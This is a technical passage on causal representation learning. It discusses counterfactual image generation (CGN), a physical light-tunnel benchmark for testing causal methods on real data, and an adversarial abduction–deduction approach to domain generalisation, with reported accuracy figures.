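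Ahuja and colleagues place their work on a ladder with three levels of data: observations, interventions, and counterfactual pairs that record the same case before and after a change. The weakly supervised methods in earlier sections used counterfactual pairs, which carry more information than two unconnected collections of images. A simulator can easily produce such pairs, but in medicine, for instance, nobody can observe the same patient on the same day both with and without a treatment. Researchers can instead assume something about how noise enters, such as that it is added in the same way at every size. This excludes the rival model, but the assumption has to come from knowledge of the subject.

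### Generating counterfactual images

Two well-known designs build the structural equations into an image generator. CausalVAE passes independent noise terms through a layer of learned causal links, then decodes the result. Deep structural causal models use invertible networks to recover the noise for a given case, as the abduction step requires.

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, took a simpler structure and tested whether the resulting images are useful. Their generator has one network for an object's shape, one for its texture and one for the background. A fixed formula combines the outputs:

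image = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b,

where m is a mask that is close to 1 inside the object and close to 0 outside, f is the texture, b is the background, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Each network receives its own class label, so the generator can draw a rabbit with the texture of a cabbage in a valley. Changing the background label while keeping the noise fixed shows the same object somewhere else.

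They used the images to train classifiers meant to rely on shape alone. In three versions of the MNIST digits, colour or texture almost always matched the digit during training but was random in the test. The table shows test accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 10%. Of the rival methods, IRM trains predictors to work across several training environments, and LNTL trains features to carry no information about colour.

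| Training | One colour | Two colours | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Original and ordinary generated images | 40.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| IRM, best version reported | 59.8 | 78.9 | 76.8 |
| LNTL | 81.8 | 69.9 | 11.5 |
| Original and counterfactual images | 95.1 | 89.0 | 85.7 |

Ordinary generated images barely helped, so the improvement comes from breaking the link between shape and appearance rather than from having more images. Sauer and Geiger also built more prior knowledge into their method than the competing methods had, by specifying the three parts and how they combine.

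The benefits were smaller on ImageNet photographs. A standard classifier followed shape in 21% of images whose shape and texture belonged to different classes, compared with 55% for a classifier head trained on the counterfactual images to attend to shape. The full classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.0%. In another test, counterfactual training narrowed the accuracy gap between images with matching backgrounds and images with random ones from 7.3 to 3.3 percentage points. Most of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on matching backgrounds, which fell from 86.2% to 83.4%, while accuracy on random backgrounds rose from 78.9% to 80.1%.

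These images address a narrower question than the one in the third row of the size and brightness table. Shape, texture and background don't affect one another in this model, so changing one doesn't require calculating its effects on the others. The generator also starts from noise it sampled itself, so it never has to recover the noise behind an existing photograph. In effect, it recombines separated factors, and the results support disentanglement more as a way of editing images than as a way of answering causal questions.

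The design depends on images with one clear object in front of a background. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, also criticises the design as computationally demanding and hard to generalise. Sauer and Geiger trained the ImageNet version on a single graphics card in 12 hours, but only because they started from large networks that others had already trained.

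### A light tunnel

Tests of causal representations on real data usually have no known answer to check against. For example, Squires and colleagues applied their method to measurements of gene activity in single cells, whose true factors are unknown. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a physical device whose factors they controlled.

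The device is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarising filters in between. Five inputs determine what the camera records: the levels of red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The filters dim the light by an amount that depends on the squared cosine of the angle between them, and reflections at the edge of the picture reveal each angle separately. A network trained with labels could reliably recover all five inputs from the images, so the images contain enough information to determine them.

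Gamella and colleagues chose the inputs to satisfy each method's assumptions about causes, then tested one method from each of three families. They ran every method on the real recordings and on a noise-free simulation of the tunnel.

The first method, contrastive learning, compares ordinary data with data from an intervention on each input. Its average correlation with the true inputs was 0.89 in simulation and 0.29 on the real images. On the real data, the causal links it produced also differed greatly across five runs. Because the two settings differ mainly in noise, Gamella and colleagues concluded that the method is highly sensitive to it. The theory behind this method shares a weak point with the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, the assumption that the factors determine the image exactly.

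The second method looks for what two kinds of measurement have in common. It recovered the colour of the light from the camera and the light sensors. It failed to recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, although those sensors measure the angles almost perfectly. The network had learned the angles from the sensor readings but not from the images.

The third, CITRIS, learns from sequences and receives a record of which input changed at each step. Its coordinates explained on average about 9% of the variance in the inputs they were supposed to represent. They explained only 12% in simulation, where there is no noise, so noise can't be the main reason for the failure.

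These results are strong evidence against the three methods as they stood, because the researchers used the original code, searched widely for good settings and consulted the developers of the first two methods. They couldn't rule out that other network designs or more data would make the second and third work. The tunnel experiment can also test only whether a method copes with a real camera, not whether its assumptions about causes hold in nature, because the experimenters' own program generated the causal links among the inputs. A method that passed might still fail on a more complicated system.

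### Using causal structure without recovering the factors

If recovering the factors is this difficult, it may be better to do without them. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, apply causal reasoning to a prediction task without trying to identify any hidden variable. Their aim is to predict a label y from an input x in a new domain, when a hidden factor u affects both. Any prediction splits into two parts:

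P(y | x) = Σ_u P(u | x) P(y | x, u).

Abduction infers the hidden factor u from the input x, and deduction then predicts the label y from both x and u. In one example, people answer moral questions, where x is the question, y is the answer and u is the person's values. A new group of respondents may hold different values, which changes the abduction step. But people with the same values should answer the same question in the same way, so the deduction step still applies to the new group.

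The data determine only the combined prediction. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question. Half of the respondents might be individualists, of whom 90% say yes, and half collectivists, of whom 30% do. Or 80% might be individualists, of whom 70% say yes, and 20% collectivists, of whom 20% do. Both accounts give 60%, but in a new group with only 20% individualists, the first predicts 42% and the second 30%. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call this dependence between the two parts entanglement, a word also used in a different sense for codes that mix factors.

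Their method allows for all such accounts. It starts from a network's internal code and assumes that simple linear models can recover both parts from it. An adversary and a learner then take turns. The adversary searches for changes to the code that alter the abduction, preserve the deduction and remain consistent with the training data. The learner adjusts the classifier to perform as well as possible in the worst case the adversary has found. Under the paper's assumptions, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, this procedure finds the classifier with the best worst-case performance. One of those assumptions concerns the unseen domain and can't be checked in advance.

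The clearest result comes from another coloured version of MNIST, where the task is to distinguish digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour usually indicates the correct label in two of the domains and the wrong label in the third. After training on the first two, 14 established methods were right about 10% of the time in the third, much worse than guessing, because they had learned to rely on colour. The new method reached 76.0%. When either of the other two domains was held out instead, it scored about 72%, similar to most of the other methods but below the best, which reached 82.0% and 76.5%.

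On ordinary images the advantage is small or absent. The method had the best average on OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects in four visual styles, with 69.3% compared with 68.7% for the next-best method. On PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 84.6%, slightly below the 85.5% of ordinary training. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim attribute this to their main assumption failing, because a change of style can alter how an outline relates to its label, which changes the deduction too.
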